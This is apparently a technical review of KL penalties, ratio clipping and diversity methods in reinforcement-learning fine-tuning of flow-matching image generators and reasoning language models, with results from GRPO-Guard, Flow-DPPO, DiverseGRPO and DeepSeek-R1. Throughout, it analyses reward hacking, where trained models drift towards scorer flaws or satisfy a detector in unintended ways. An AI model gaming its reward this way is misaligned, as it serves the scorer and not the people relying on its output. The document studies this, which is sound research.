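Unlike a KL penalty, clipping needs no predictions from a reference model, but it limits only how much the model changes in each round, and many small changes can add up to a large one. Ordinary clipping also works badly on flow-matching models. GRPO-Guard and Flow-DPPO fix much of that problem and usually gain more reward with less damage, but neither pulls the model back towards its starting point.

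### How small updates add up

With the sampler's noise fixed, the KL divergence between two models at a step is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations of the noise. An update with a KL divergence of one millionth from the previous policy therefore moves the mean by √0.000002, or about 0.0014 standard deviations. The table shows where the model ends up after 1,000 such updates.

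| Direction of the updates | Distance from the base model | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.41 | 1 |
| A tenth of each update's length in a shared direction, the rest independent | 0.15 | 0.011 |
| All independent | 0.045 | 0.001 |

When the updates all point the same way, their lengths add, so the distance grows a thousandfold and the KL a millionfold. When their directions are independent, the squared lengths add on average instead, so the KL grows only a thousandfold. Even a small component shared by all the updates soon accounts for most of the KL, as the middle row shows.

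The component that updates share probably comes from reward hacking. If a scorer gives slightly higher marks to plain backgrounds, it does so in every batch, and every update pushes the model the same way. Random errors in the gradient mostly cancel over many updates. A limit on each update is therefore least effective against systematic drift, which matters most.

A tighter limit slows this drift but doesn't stop it. If every update is half as long, the KL from the base model is a quarter as large after the same number of updates, but the model still moves the original distance if training runs twice as long. The KL term, by contrast, pulls the model back harder the further it has moved from the base model.

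Clipping never acts when the trainer makes only one update per batch. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with GRPO to solve arithmetic puzzles. Training was stable with two updates per batch, but with one, the model improved at first, then collapsed within 800 steps and ended far from its starting point. Adding a small KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse, so a weak reference penalty can't always replace a limit on each update.

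### Why clipping misses large updates in flow models

Let a be the distance between the new and old policies' means for one step, in standard deviations of the sampler's noise. The old policy drew the step, so the logarithm of its probability ratio is

log ρ = a·z − a²/2

where z is a standard Gaussian draw. The average of log ρ is −a²/2, which is exactly minus the KL divergence between the two policies. In GRPO-Guard, Wang and colleagues trace the failure of clipping to this negative shift. They measured ratios in Flow-GRPO and found that the average fell below 1, so steps rarely reached the upper clipping limit.

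This explanation is incomplete, because a negative average for log ρ doesn't by itself put the average of ρ below 1. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (Wang, Priye and colleagues, 2026) shows that the full ratio averages exactly 1 under the old policy, with a few large values balancing many small ones. Practical code, however, averages the log-probability over the latent instead of summing it. This shrinks log ρ so much that the few large values disappear, and the average ratio falls below 1.

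An example shows how lopsided clipping becomes. Suppose an update shifts each of the 65,536 numbers in a 512 × 512 image's latent by 0.01 standard deviations. The averaged log-ratio then has a mean of −0.00005 and a standard deviation of 0.000039. Flow-GRPO's clipping range in the GRPO-Guard experiments is 0.0001, which is so small because of the averaging. About 10% of steps fall below the lower limit, but only 0.006% rise above the upper one. (The example ignores the fact that training raises the ratios of high-scoring samples in particular, so it illustrates the imbalance and doesn't predict actual clipping rates.)

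Flow-GRPO therefore checks the model's retreat from bad images while leaving its pursuit of high scores almost free.

The same change in velocity also spreads log ρ nine times as widely at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9, so one clipping range can't suit both steps. Wang and colleagues found large numbers of ratios below the lower clipping limit only at the last denoising step.

### How GRPO-Guard repairs the ratio

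GRPO-Guard keeps clipping but changes the ratio that it clips. Its ratio normalisation, called RatioNorm, is

log ρ̂ = σ_t·√h·[log ρ + ‖μ_θ − μ_old‖² / (2σ_t²·h)]

The added fraction is the KL from the old policy, which cancels the negative shift and centres the log-ratio on zero. Multiplying by σ_t·√h, the standard deviation of the step's noise, then removes the dependence on the noise level and leaves the shift in the mean multiplied by the random draw. With equal steps and Flow-GRPO's schedule, a given change in velocity now produces the same spread in the rescaled log-ratio at every t, so one clipping range can work for the whole path.

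RatioNorm leaves each step's gradient proportional to the step's length h, so long steps would still dominate the update. GRPO-Guard therefore also divides each step's loss by h. Wang and colleagues measured gradient sizes that varied across denoising steps by a factor of about 20 in Flow-GRPO and about 2.5 in GRPO-Guard.

They tested the parts separately by training SD3.5-M on the OCR reward for 480 steps. Centring the log-ratio alone greatly reduced the fall in the gold score. Equalising the spread reduced it further but slightly slowed the rise in the proxy reward. The gradient weights from an earlier method, TempFlow-GRPO, made the reward rise much faster, but image quality also began to fall much sooner.

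The table compares the full method with its two baselines. The gold score here is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, each divided by the base model's value, so the base model scores 1.00.

| Model and training reward | Steps | Baseline: proxy / gold | GRPO-Guard: proxy / gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, GenEval | 1,860 | Flow-GRPO: 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.95 / 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M, OCR | 480 | Flow-GRPO: 0.94 / 0.88 | 0.93 / 0.99 |
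| SD3.5-M, PickScore | 1,020 | Flow-GRPO: 23.1 / 1.16 | 23.3 / 1.20 |
| FLUX, GenEval | 1,260 | DanceGRPO: 0.80 / 0.88 | 0.81 / 1.02 |
| FLUX, OCR | 540 | DanceGRPO: 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.89 / 1.02 |

Wang and colleagues state in their supplement that none of these runs used a KL loss. The table therefore compares better clipping with worse clipping and does not include Flow-GRPO with its KL penalty.

In each row of that comparison, the proxy scores are almost equal and the gold score is higher with GRPO-Guard. On the OCR task, GRPO-Guard avoided nearly all of SD3.5-M's loss in gold score. On GenEval it avoided only about a third, and SD3.5-M's ImageReward fell from 1.06 to 0.87. In Liu and colleagues' GenEval experiment, training with the KL term raised ImageReward by 0.16. The two papers used different test prompts and training lengths, but on this task the KL term seems to protect quality better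 than corrected clipping.

In the PickScore row, the gold score rose even for Flow-GRPO, so it didn't reflect the loss of variety. In Wang and colleagues' sample images, Flow-GRPO produced almost the same face from different seeds and distorted people's bodies. GRPO-Guard's faces look more varied, but the paper doesn't measure diversity.

GRPO-Guard also used a lower learning rate than Flow-GRPO on SD3.5-M (0.0001 versus 0.0003). Its different gradient scale may justify the lower rate, but a lower rate can reduce drift by itself, and equal proxy scores don't rule out that effect.

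Later experiments suggest that RatioNorm alone doesn't keep training stable. Wang, Priye and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on PickScore in small single-GPU runs and checked it on 256 validation prompts. With RatioNorm, PickScore fell from 0.8325 after 40 steps to 0.8126 after 80 (these scores use a smaller scale than the table). Their own method predicts the ratio's mean and spread from the shift in the policy, then weakens updates at steps that have moved too far. With this method, PickScore kept improving. On 762 other prompts, its best checkpoint scored 0.8358, compared with 0.8283 for RatioNorm's best.

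The advantage was smaller on FLUX, where the method of Wang, Priye and colleagues matched plain Flow-GRPO on PickScore and showed no clear difference on GenEval. The decline under RatioNorm included a fall in the training reward itself, so it shows instability rather than reward hacking. It is therefore weak evidence on whether a reference penalty would be needed.

### Flow-DPPO measures the change directly

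Ping, Zhou and colleagues, in *Flow-DPPO* (June 2026), argue that recentring the ratio leaves a more basic problem unsolved. Each ratio comes from one noisy sample, so it is a poor estimate of how far the policy has moved. The standard deviation of log ρ is √(2·KL). If the KL from the old policy is 0.02, the standard deviation is 0.2, and about 31% of full ratios fall outside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2. The policy has moved by the same amount in every case, so only the random draw determines which ratios fall outside the range.

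In flow models, a better measurement takes little extra computation, because the exact KL can be calculated from the two policies' means alone. The trainer stores the old mean when it generates the image and already computes the new one to obtain the ratio. In language models, the exact KL requires a sum over the whole vocabulary at every word, so the corresponding method uses approximations.

Flow-DPPO replaces clipping with a mask that removes a step from the update only if both of these conditions hold:

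- The KL from the old policy exceeds a threshold δ.
- The update would push the policy further away. This means that the advantage is positive and the ratio already exceeds 1, or the advantage is negative and the ratio is already below 1.

Suppose a high-scoring image contains a step whose KL is over the threshold. If the step's ratio is 1.001, the mask blocks the update, because making the step even more probable would normally increase the divergence. If the ratio is 0.999, the mask allows the update, because it moves the policy back towards the old one.

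The direction test is essential. When Ping and colleagues removed every step over the threshold regardless of direction, training collapsed, apparently because no update could bring those steps back within the limit. They also found that lowering the threshold from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ slowed early learning but made training more stable and slightly improved the final score.

The mask's test is still an approximation. For a very small update, the KL rises only when the advantage and log ρ − KL have the same sign. The mask's simpler test gives the same result while the KL is close to zero, but the result can differ once the policy has moved further. Like clipping, the mask also has no effect on the first update after a new batch, and it can't stop updates driven by other images from pushing a step past the threshold.

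*DiffusionART* (2026) extends the idea to deterministic sampling, where the ordinary KL gives no usable finite measure of change. It computes the KL that the current and old policies would have if the sampler added noise, then masks updates in a similar way. This also limits how far the current policy moves from the old one.

### Rewards, drift and forgetting

Ping and colleagues trained SD3.5-M and FLUX2-klein-base-9B on GenEval2 alone, then tested them on an unrelated set of prompts. The last column gives the KL from the base model, in thousandths.

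| Model and method | GenEval2 (%) | PickScore on unrelated prompts | KL from base (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, base | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0 |
| SD3.5-M, Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 19.33 | 2.34 |
| SD3.5-M, GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 19.94 | 2.05 |
| SD3.5-M, Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 20.45 | 1.16 |
| FLUX2, base | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0 |
| FLUX2, Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.77 |
| FLUX2, GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 18.45 | 1.07 |
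| FLUX2, Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.17 |

On SD3.5-M, Flow-DPPO gained 50% more on GenEval2 than Flow-GRPO did, with half the KL from the base model. On FLUX2, Flow-DPPO's KL was less than a quarter of Flow-GRPO's, and the comparison is cleaner because the two reached nearly the same score. When Ping and colleagues added CLIP score, PickScore and HPSv2 to the reward, Flow-DPPO reached 57.7 on GenEval2 with FLUX2, against 46.8 for Flow-GRPO and 49.0 for GRPO-Guard. These results are good evidence that controlling each update more accurately can reduce total drift for a given gain in reward.

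Limiting each update doesn't guarantee less drift, however. GRPO-Guard ended further from the base model than Flow-GRPO in all three FLUX2 settings for which Ping and colleagues report drift, and in the single-reward setting its PickScore on unrelated prompts fell well below the base model's. Flow-DPPO also had an exception on FLUX2 when combined with CPS, a sampler that adds less excess noise. It ended with almost three times the KL of the ordinary clipped version (0.68 against 0.24), but scored higher on GenEval2 (92.6 against 82.7).

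The comparison may be unfair to GRPO-Guard. Ping and colleagues gave every method a learning rate of 0.0003, three times what GRPO-Guard's developers used on SD3.5-M, and set GRPO-Guard's clipping range to 4 × 10⁻⁶, twice what its developers used for GenEval. Both choices allow larger updates. The trainer also added noise at three randomly chosen steps from the first half of denoising, so training left out the final, low-noise steps where GRPO-Guard's developers had found ordinary clipping most uneven.

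Flow-DPPO slowed forgetting but didn't stop it. With every method, scores on unrelated prompts rose early in training, probably because the images became more attractive overall, and then fell as the models specialised in GenEval2. Flow-DPPO's scores fell less. Forgetting could worsen in a longer run, since the threshold resets each time the old policy is replaced.

Flow-DPPO's results on SD3.5-M illustrate how drift accumulates across updates. The final KL of 0.00116 is 11,600 times the per-update threshold of 10⁻⁷. KL grows with the square of the number of equal moves in one direction, so if both figures use the same scale, about 108 moves of the maximum allowed size would cover that distance.

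The mask has a clearer advantage when a trainer reuses images. Generating images takes a lot of compute, so Ping and colleagues tried training twice on each batch of SD3.5-M images, at the usual batch size and at half that size. Reusing images lets the policy move further from the one that generated them, which makes accurate limits more important. A limit on each update should control this movement well, but a reference penalty isn't designed to. In these runs, Flow-GRPO levelled off or got worse, while Flow-DPPO kept improving.

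### Did these runs also have a KL term?

The objective in Flow-DPPO includes both the mask and a reference penalty, but the main runs probably didn't use the penalty. The hyperparameters listed for those runs include no value for β. In a separate test of the penalty, Ping and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as improving on the "unregularized baseline", which suggests that their default was zero.

That test is more informative about the two restraints than the main results are. It used FLUX2 with several rewards and the CPS sampler, apparently with Flow-DPPO's mask in place. As described earlier, the light penalty raised the final GenEval2 score and lowered no other reward. If the mask was on, the reference penalty still helped even with each update limited, at least when some rewards were easier to exploit than others. However, all the scores that Ping and colleagues report for this test were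 part of the reward, so none is an independent check on quality.

In a closer comparison in the GRPO-Guard supplement, Wang and colleagues trained four models on the OCR task, using Flow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard each with and without a KL term of strength 0.04. When both methods used the term, GRPO-Guard learned faster and reached a higher gold score, so better clipping is useful even with a reference penalty. Wang and colleagues attribute this to GRPO-Guard removing only harmful updates, whereas the KL term restrains every change. But GRPO-Guard limits updates based on their size, so it doesn't stop a long series of small updates towards a flaw in the scorer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't eliminate reward hacking caused by the reward model.

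The supplement plots these four runs without giving final scores and doesn't compare them at equal reward, so it doesn't show whether GRPO-Guard's images were better with the KL term than without it when both models could draw text equally well. No published study appears to make that comparison for GRPO-Guard or Flow-DPPO, so nobody has shown that either method can replace the term.

Some newer work keeps the two restraints separate. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) describes DFR, a method that measures each update against a slowly updated copy of the model and also penalises differences in velocity from the frozen pretrained model. Passaro, Lee and colleagues criticise the velocity penalty as indirect, because it can penalise a change in the denoising path that leaves the distribution of finished images unchanged. They still keep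 it for stability and "to limit drift", and add a reward for preserving the distribution of images. On GenEval and OCR, this increased diversity by up to 29% over baselines with only the velocity penalty, at matched reward. The result supports adding to the penalty but doesn't test removing it, because both sides of the comparison had a frozen reference.

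## What does the term preserve, and what does it prevent the model from learning?

The KL term barely reduces the model's overall skill on GenEval. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Cheng Zhang and Jiesong Liu compared two public SD3.5-M models from the Flow-GRPO team, one trained with the penalty and one without. Both learned to place objects left of, right of, above and below each other, which the base model usually fails to do. The penalty kept the model from changing how it draws a few unusual phrases, and it preserved the model's ability to handle some prompts that the KL-free model could no longer handle. It preserved variety less well, and the average distance between images of the same prompt still fell by a third.

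### Two ways to raise a score

Zhang and Liu generated 32 images for each of the 553 official GenEval prompts, none of which appeared in Flow-GRPO's training set. Every model started from the same 32 noise seeds and used a deterministic sampler, so any difference between the images comes from the models. An image counts as correct only if it contains exactly the requested number of each object, whereas the official rule usually allows extra ones.

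Pass@1 is the chance that a single image is correct. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 images is correct. Training can raise pass@1 by sharpening, which makes existing successes more frequent, or by unlocking, which produces successes on prompts that the base model failed in all 32 attempts. A base model with a true success rate of 5% on a prompt would still fail all 32 attempts 19% of the time.

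Zhang and Liu call a whole skill "unlocked" when the base model can't match one attempt by the trained model even with 32 attempts. They call it "sharpened" when the base model can match that one attempt with 32 or fewer and pass@32 rises by no more than 0.02. Each cell below gives pass@1, then pass@32.

| Skill | Base model | With KL | Without KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 0.84 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
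| Two objects | 0.50 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Colours | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.89 / 0.97 | 0.93 / 0.99 |
| Spatial relations | 0.16 / 0.69 | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| Attribute binding | 0.37 / 0.90 | 0.79 / 0.98 | 0.80 / 0.98 |
| All prompts | 0.51 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 |

The two trained models differ by 0.01 overall, and their 95% intervals overlap on every skill. Training with the penalty made the model more reliable on the first four skills. The base model could already solve nearly all of those prompts some of the time, so there was little new learning for the penalty to prevent. For skills other than spatial relations, picking the best of eight base-model images with the same detector would recover 90% of the penalised model's gain.

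### The penalty did not block a new skill

Spatial relations are a good test of whether the penalty prevents learning, because the base model never solved 31 of the 100 prompts. Both trained models solved all 31, and their mean success rates were 0.93 with the penalty and 0.92 without it. For "a dog right of a tie", the base model usually draws a dog wearing a tie. The penalised model draws the two separately and gets 29 of 32 images right.

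Even when Zhang and Liu drew 128 images per prompt, the base model produced no correct image for 11 of the 31 prompts. The penalised model solved those 11 at a mean rate of 0.92. Across the 31 prompts, the base model often drew both objects but arranged them as asked in only 5% of those images, compared with 98% for the penalised model.

The ideal solution to the penalised objective suggests why the penalty allowed such a large change. Under this reward, an image with both objects in the wrong arrangement earns 0.75, and one with the right arrangement earns 1. At β = 0.04 on the raw reward, the 0.25 difference multiplies the odds of the right arrangement by e^6.25, or about 520. Starting odds of 1 to 19 become 27 to 1, a success rate of 96%. Standardising the rewards weakens the penalty further.

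The model also can't learn the new arrangement from a prompt's group of images unless at least one of them has it. Zhang and Liu's explanation is that the base model fails on many relation prompts for the same reason, so learning from its successes on some of them changes shared weights in ways that also fix the others. Relation prompts make up 41% of Flow-GRPO's training samples, so this could happen often. Zhang and Liu did not measure whether the gradients from different prompts align.

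Their own small runs support the explanation and show that the model learns to solve previously unsolved prompts late in training. They trained with β = 0.04 on relation prompts alone and left out 20 of the 80 object types. On previously unsolved prompts with familiar objects, the success rate was 3% after 26,000 images and 45% after 78,000. On prompts with at least one unfamiliar object, it reached only 13%. They did not run a comparison without the KL penalty, so the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty contributed to the delay.

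### Purple bears and brown oranges

The penalty limited what the model learned on some colour prompts. The base model never solved four of them. The penalised model solved one, "a purple carrot", and the KL-free model solved all four. Mean success rates on the four were 0.16 with the penalty and 0.73 without it.

Two of those extra successes reflect the detector more than the model's skill. For "a purple bear", the base model draws a purple toy, which the detector labels "teddy bear", a separate category. When Zhang and Liu rescored the images against that category, they all passed. The penalised model still draws the toy. The KL-free model draws an animal in all 32 images, which the detector accepts, but in one pale style and with nearly the same composition. For "a brown orange", the penalised model draws an orange-coloured fruit, while the KL-free model draws a dried slice. A person might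 prefer the toy bear, and the dried slice is at best an odd way to satisfy the prompt.

The next table gives the number of correct images out of 32 for prompts on which the two trained models differ most.

| Prompt | Base model | With KL | Without KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purple bear | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| A brown orange | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| An orange handbag and a green carrot | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| A red orange and a purple broccoli | 1 | 0 | 26 |
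| A white sandwich | 9 | 27 | 1 |
| A cow and a horse | 9 | 30 | 3 |
| A red umbrella and a blue couch | 24 | 31 | 9 |

With the handbag and the carrot, the penalty seems to have slowed the model's learning of a real skill. Across the ten attribute-binding prompts that the base model never solved, the mean success rate was 0.24 with the penalty and 0.40 without it.

In these cases, the toy bear is more likely to appear because the base model almost never draws a purple animal, leaving training with no success to reinforce, than because the penalised objective prefers it. The published scoring rule gives 0 for a missed bear and 1 for a detected one, and at β = 0.04 that difference is large enough to outweigh a very low probability under the base model. Without the penalty, changes learned on other prompts can accidentally lead the model to draw the animal, but the KL term counteracts such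 changes wherever the word "bear" occurs in training.

### What the KL-free model lost

Removing the penalty also made the model worse on some prompts. Without it, the success rate on ten prompts ended more than 0.1 below the base model's, compared with one prompt when the penalty was kept. Nine of those ten had improved under the penalty. Training was maximising this same score, but the average hides the losses because the KL-free model gained on other prompts. The two models differ by more than 0.1 on 117 of the 553 prompts, with the KL-free model ahead on 62 and the penalised model on 55.

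Some of the 117 differences are noise, since a success rate of 0.9 measured on 32 images has a standard error of about 0.05. Having only one model of each kind is a larger problem. A second KL-free run might keep the white sandwich and lose something else, so the total number of losses, ten versus one, is better evidence than the result on any single prompt. The detector used to score these images also supplied the training reward, and no people checked its results.

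### Why different seeds end in the same image

Zhang and Liu measured variety on 200 prompts as the mean distance between eight images in the features of DINOv2, an image-recognition network. The distance fell from 0.36 for the base model to 0.24 for the penalised one. Among correct images alone, it still fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so not all of the drop comes from having fewer failed images, which tend to be varied. They did not measure the KL-free model, but its sample images look even more alike.

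By contrast, He and colleagues' penalised GenEval run kept nearly all of its variety. That run stopped at a GenEval score of 0.81, while this model reached about 0.95. The set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that the penalty preserves less variety as the model improves.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, describe the collapse with a simple equation. Suppose a prompt's images fall into several kinds, such as front and side portraits. Kind k has a share w_k of the images and an average reward r_k, and training changes its share at the rate

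dw_k/dt = w_k·(r_k − average reward over all images)

Without a KL penalty, the ratio between two kinds of image grows exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards. However small the difference, the kind with the higher reward eventually displaces the other, and standardising the rewards speeds this up when the difference is small. With a KL penalty, the ratio settles at the odds given by the exponential tilt.

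Researchers call this behaviour mode-seeking, because the model concentrates on one high-reward region instead of covering them all. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to the goal of maximising average reward. In this account, a KL term only counteracts that goal, and needs careful tuning to do so. The paper's remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that common outcomes receive less reward. This is hard to apply directly to flow-matching image generators, because the exact probability of a finished image is impractical to compute.

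A flow model loses diversity in its mapping from noise to image. When an update makes a rewarded path more probable, it also changes the velocity field around that path, so nearby seeds begin to produce the same image. This happens even though the starting noise and the noise added at each step remain as random as before.

Rewarding the policy for keeping its choices random, a common remedy for lost diversity in language models, doesn't work here. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the noise schedule alone fixes the entropy, or randomness, of each denoising step, so entropy stays constant even as the images become more alike. When they trained FLUX on PickScore, the distance between images in DINO features was 0.53 with the usual entropy bonus and 0.54 without it.

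### Why the KL term is a weak guard for variety

The KL term averages over images that the current model produces. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a divergence in this direction penalises a model only where it places probability. The term therefore penalises the model for drawing things the reference model rarely would, but penalises it comparatively little for ceasing to draw things the reference model would. If the reference model draws 100 kinds of image equally often and the trained model keeps only one, the KL is ln 100, or 4.6. At β = 0.04, the penalty for that collapse is 0.18 in reward. Averaging over the reference model's images instead would make the penalty infinite.

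*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that once the model stops sampling a kind of image, the penalty has no examples with which to bring it back. For flow models, this claim is too strong at the start of denoising. Every image begins from fresh Gaussian noise, so the trainer keeps comparing the trained model with the reference model across the whole range of starting points. However, Flow-GRPO's penalty gives those early steps the least weight.

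Kinds of image can also merge without any of them disappearing. *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) works out a case in which the reference model produces several Gaussian clusters of width σ₀, and the reward falls with the squared distance from a single target. Even the exact optimum of the penalised objective draws all the clusters towards the target and multiplies the gaps between them by

τ² / (σ₀² + τ²), where τ² = β/(2λ)

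Here λ is the weight on the reward. When τ² is a ninth of σ₀², the gaps shrink to a tenth of their original size.

### DiverseGRPO moves the constraint to the early steps

Liu, Huang and colleagues tested which denoising steps affect diversity most. They let several images share the first part of their denoising path and then separate, and used DreamSim, a network fitted to people's judgements of visual similarity, to measure how alike the resulting images were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity.

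DiverseGRPO therefore replaces the KL term with half the squared distance between the two models' means. It applies this penalty to the first four of ten training steps on SD3.5-M and drops it afterwards. Because the new penalty isn't divided by the noise variance, it no longer weights noisy early steps less than later ones. The early penalty isn't necessarily strong, however, because its overall strength still depends on the coefficient. At t = 0.9 with ten equal steps, the variance is 0.44, so with the same coefficient the new penalty would be less than half the exact KL.

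The second part of DiverseGRPO is a reward for rare images. For each prompt, the trainer groups similar images into clusters using DreamSim distances, then gives each image a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the number of images for the prompt and n the number in its cluster. If 24 images form clusters of 20 and 4, the bonuses per image are 1.10 and 2.45, respectively.

The published formula adds 0.7 times the bonus to the quality score, which gives the rarer images a lead of 0.95. Average PickScores for the trained models in the paper are about 0.88 and differ by only a few thousandths, so the bonus would far outweigh the quality score unless the code rescales one of them. Like the KL term, the bonus can't bring back a kind of image that has stopped appearing.

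DiverseGRPO raised DreamSim diversity by 13–18% over Flow-GRPO at matched quality, across SD3.5-M and FLUX. On SD3.5-M with PickScore, for instance, diversity rose from 0.128 to 0.152 while PickScore went from 0.881 to 0.884. DiverseGRPO's training bonus also uses DreamSim, but FID improved too, falling from 56 to 43. FID measures how far the images as a whole have moved from the base model's.

Liu, Huang and colleagues left the KL term out of the Flow-GRPO baseline because it slowed the gain in quality too much for a direct comparison. The 13–18% improvement is therefore over training with no penalty, and it doesn't show that an early constraint works better than an ordinary one.

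Their ablation separates the two parts only roughly. The early constraint alone preserved more variety than the baseline, and adding the bonus for rare images increased variety substantially further. The results are shown as curves of quality against diversity, without figures for each part's share. Extending the constraint to more steps helped a little more but took more computation. No run replaced the early constraint with a plain KL term of similar strength, so part of the benefit could come from having any penalty at all.

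### Is a plain KL term enough?

A light KL penalty does not preserve image diversity. Liu, Li and colleagues trained SD3.5-M with several methods, including an ordinary KL term at β = 0.001 and their own method, DRIFT. DRIFT trains on groups of similar images to exclude outliers, adds noise to the prompt's encoding, and rewards images that differ from the rest of their group. Each cell gives DreamSim diversity, then the training reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

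| Method | Trained on PickScore | Trained on HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.647 / 0.173 | 0.647 / 0.232 |
| GRPO without KL | 0.376 / 0.735 | 0.387 / 0.772 |
| GRPO with KL | 0.401 / 0.741 | 0.403 / 0.791 |
| GARDO | 0.444 / 0.854 | 0.410 / 0.822 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.440 / 0.859 | 0.407 / 0.825 |
| DRIFT | 0.469 / 0.913 | 0.446 / 0.900 |

The KL term prevented only 9% of the loss of diversity under PickScore and 6% under HPSv2, but it didn't lower the reward. DiverseGRPO's advantage over GRPO without KL was 17% under PickScore, in line with its developers' claim, but only 5% under HPSv2. Its advantage over GRPO with KL was smaller, at 10% under PickScore and 1% under HPSv2. On the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct images a set contains, DiverseGRPO did worse than plain KL under HPSv2, with 31.5 against 35.7. DiverseGRPO's higher reward was more consistent than its gain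 in diversity.

DRIFT did best on DreamSim in both columns, but it uses DreamSim in training, and its developers ran the comparison. Even so, it prevented only about a third of the loss under PickScore.

The penalty preserved more variety in Tan and colleagues' FLUX experiment, also at β = 0.001, but it removed 59% of the gain in PickScore. The base model's DINO distance of 0.70 fell to 0.54 without the penalty and 0.61 with it, so the penalty prevented 44% of the loss. One of their own methods reached the same distance of 0.61 with a slightly higher PickScore than KL-free training (0.246 against 0.243). This method adds a term to the reward based on how much the sampler's noise changes an image's high-level features, so it acts on variety that a viewer would notice.

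*AR-GRPO* (2025) also found that the penalty helps balance quality and diversity, though its generator builds images one code at a time instead of by flow matching. None of these comparisons tried a range of stronger penalties with a preference reward. A larger β would probably keep more variety but slow learning, as in He and colleagues' GenEval runs.

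## Why did language-model reasoning training drop the term, and do its reasons hold for images?

Researchers who train language models to reason gave two main reasons for dropping the KL term in 2025. They argued that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning, and that a program that checks final answers is hard to exploit. Neither reason applies well to images. Image generators have reached high scores with the penalty, and rule-based image rewards check only a small part of what the user receives.

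### From β = 0.04 to zero

GRPO had a KL penalty from the start. DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 maths questions with a KL coefficient of β = 0.04. A neural network scored the solutions, and a KL penalty was the standard way to stop a model from over-optimising such a learned reward.

A year later, DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, a reasoning model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). This time a rule-based program computed the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen reward hacking with them in large-scale training. It also cut β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the current model every 400 steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics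 competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

In March 2025, three papers set the KL penalty's weight, β, to zero. *DAPO* (2025) argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning can end up far from the initial model, so a penalty on that distance is unnecessary.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the fullest argument for dropping the term in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. A learned reward model is trained on outputs from the reference model and is accurate mainly on similar outputs. The KL term keeps the policy close enough to the reference model for the scores to be reliable. A rule that checks the answer doesn't lose accuracy as the policy moves, so the trainer can drop the term, which saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs and may improve the result.

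*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the penalty slowed training in its experiments and introduced another setting to tune. In *Magistral* (June 2025), researchers at the French company Mistral say that the model diverges substantially under GRPO with or without the penalty, so keeping a reference copy isn't worth the computation.

Later projects often dropped the KL term as part of a recipe they adopted. *UloRL* (2025), which trains models to write very long answers, and *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) both follow DAPO in removing it. But practice was split from the beginning, as *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) appeared in the same month as DAPO and kept a KL penalty.

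### How well did anyone test the removal?

Hu and colleagues ran the main direct comparison. They compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, trained with the KL term in the loss, with a KL penalty subtracted from the reward, or with neither. The version with neither had the best average score on three tests of mathematics and science, and its answers grew longest. Training without the term also did better in a second set of runs that started from a Llama 3.1 model. They report the results as curves, with no table of final scores, and they used PPO, which has a critic, rather than GRPO.

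DAPO's table of improvements has no row for the KL term. It starts from plain GRPO at 30% on AIME 2024 and adds five other changes, which bring the score to 50%. DeepSeek had reached 47% from the same base model with β = 0.001, but so many settings differ that the three-point gap can't be used to judge the penalty. The gap is also smaller than the 3.3 points that each of AIME 2024's 30 problems is worth. Open-Reasoner-Zero reached 48.1% in a tenth of the training steps, but that result can't isolate the penalty's effect either, for the same reason. Liu, Chen and colleagues assume β = 0 throughout their paper, so they don't compare training with and without the penalty.

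The stated reasons are also in tension. Mistral's researchers say the model diverges just as far with the penalty, which would mean that the penalty does little and removing it only saves compute. Hu and colleagues found that the penalty slows learning, which would mean it does restrain the model. Both can be true at different values of β, but then the claim that the KL term is unnecessary applies only to a particular penalty strength.

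The runs also differed in what else restrained the model.

| Training run | β | Allowed probability ratio | Weight updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 0.04 | Clipping has no effect | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, first stage | 0.001, with resets | Up to 11 | 16 |
| DAPO | 0 | 0.8 to 1.28 | 16 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 0 | Clipping has no effect | 1 |

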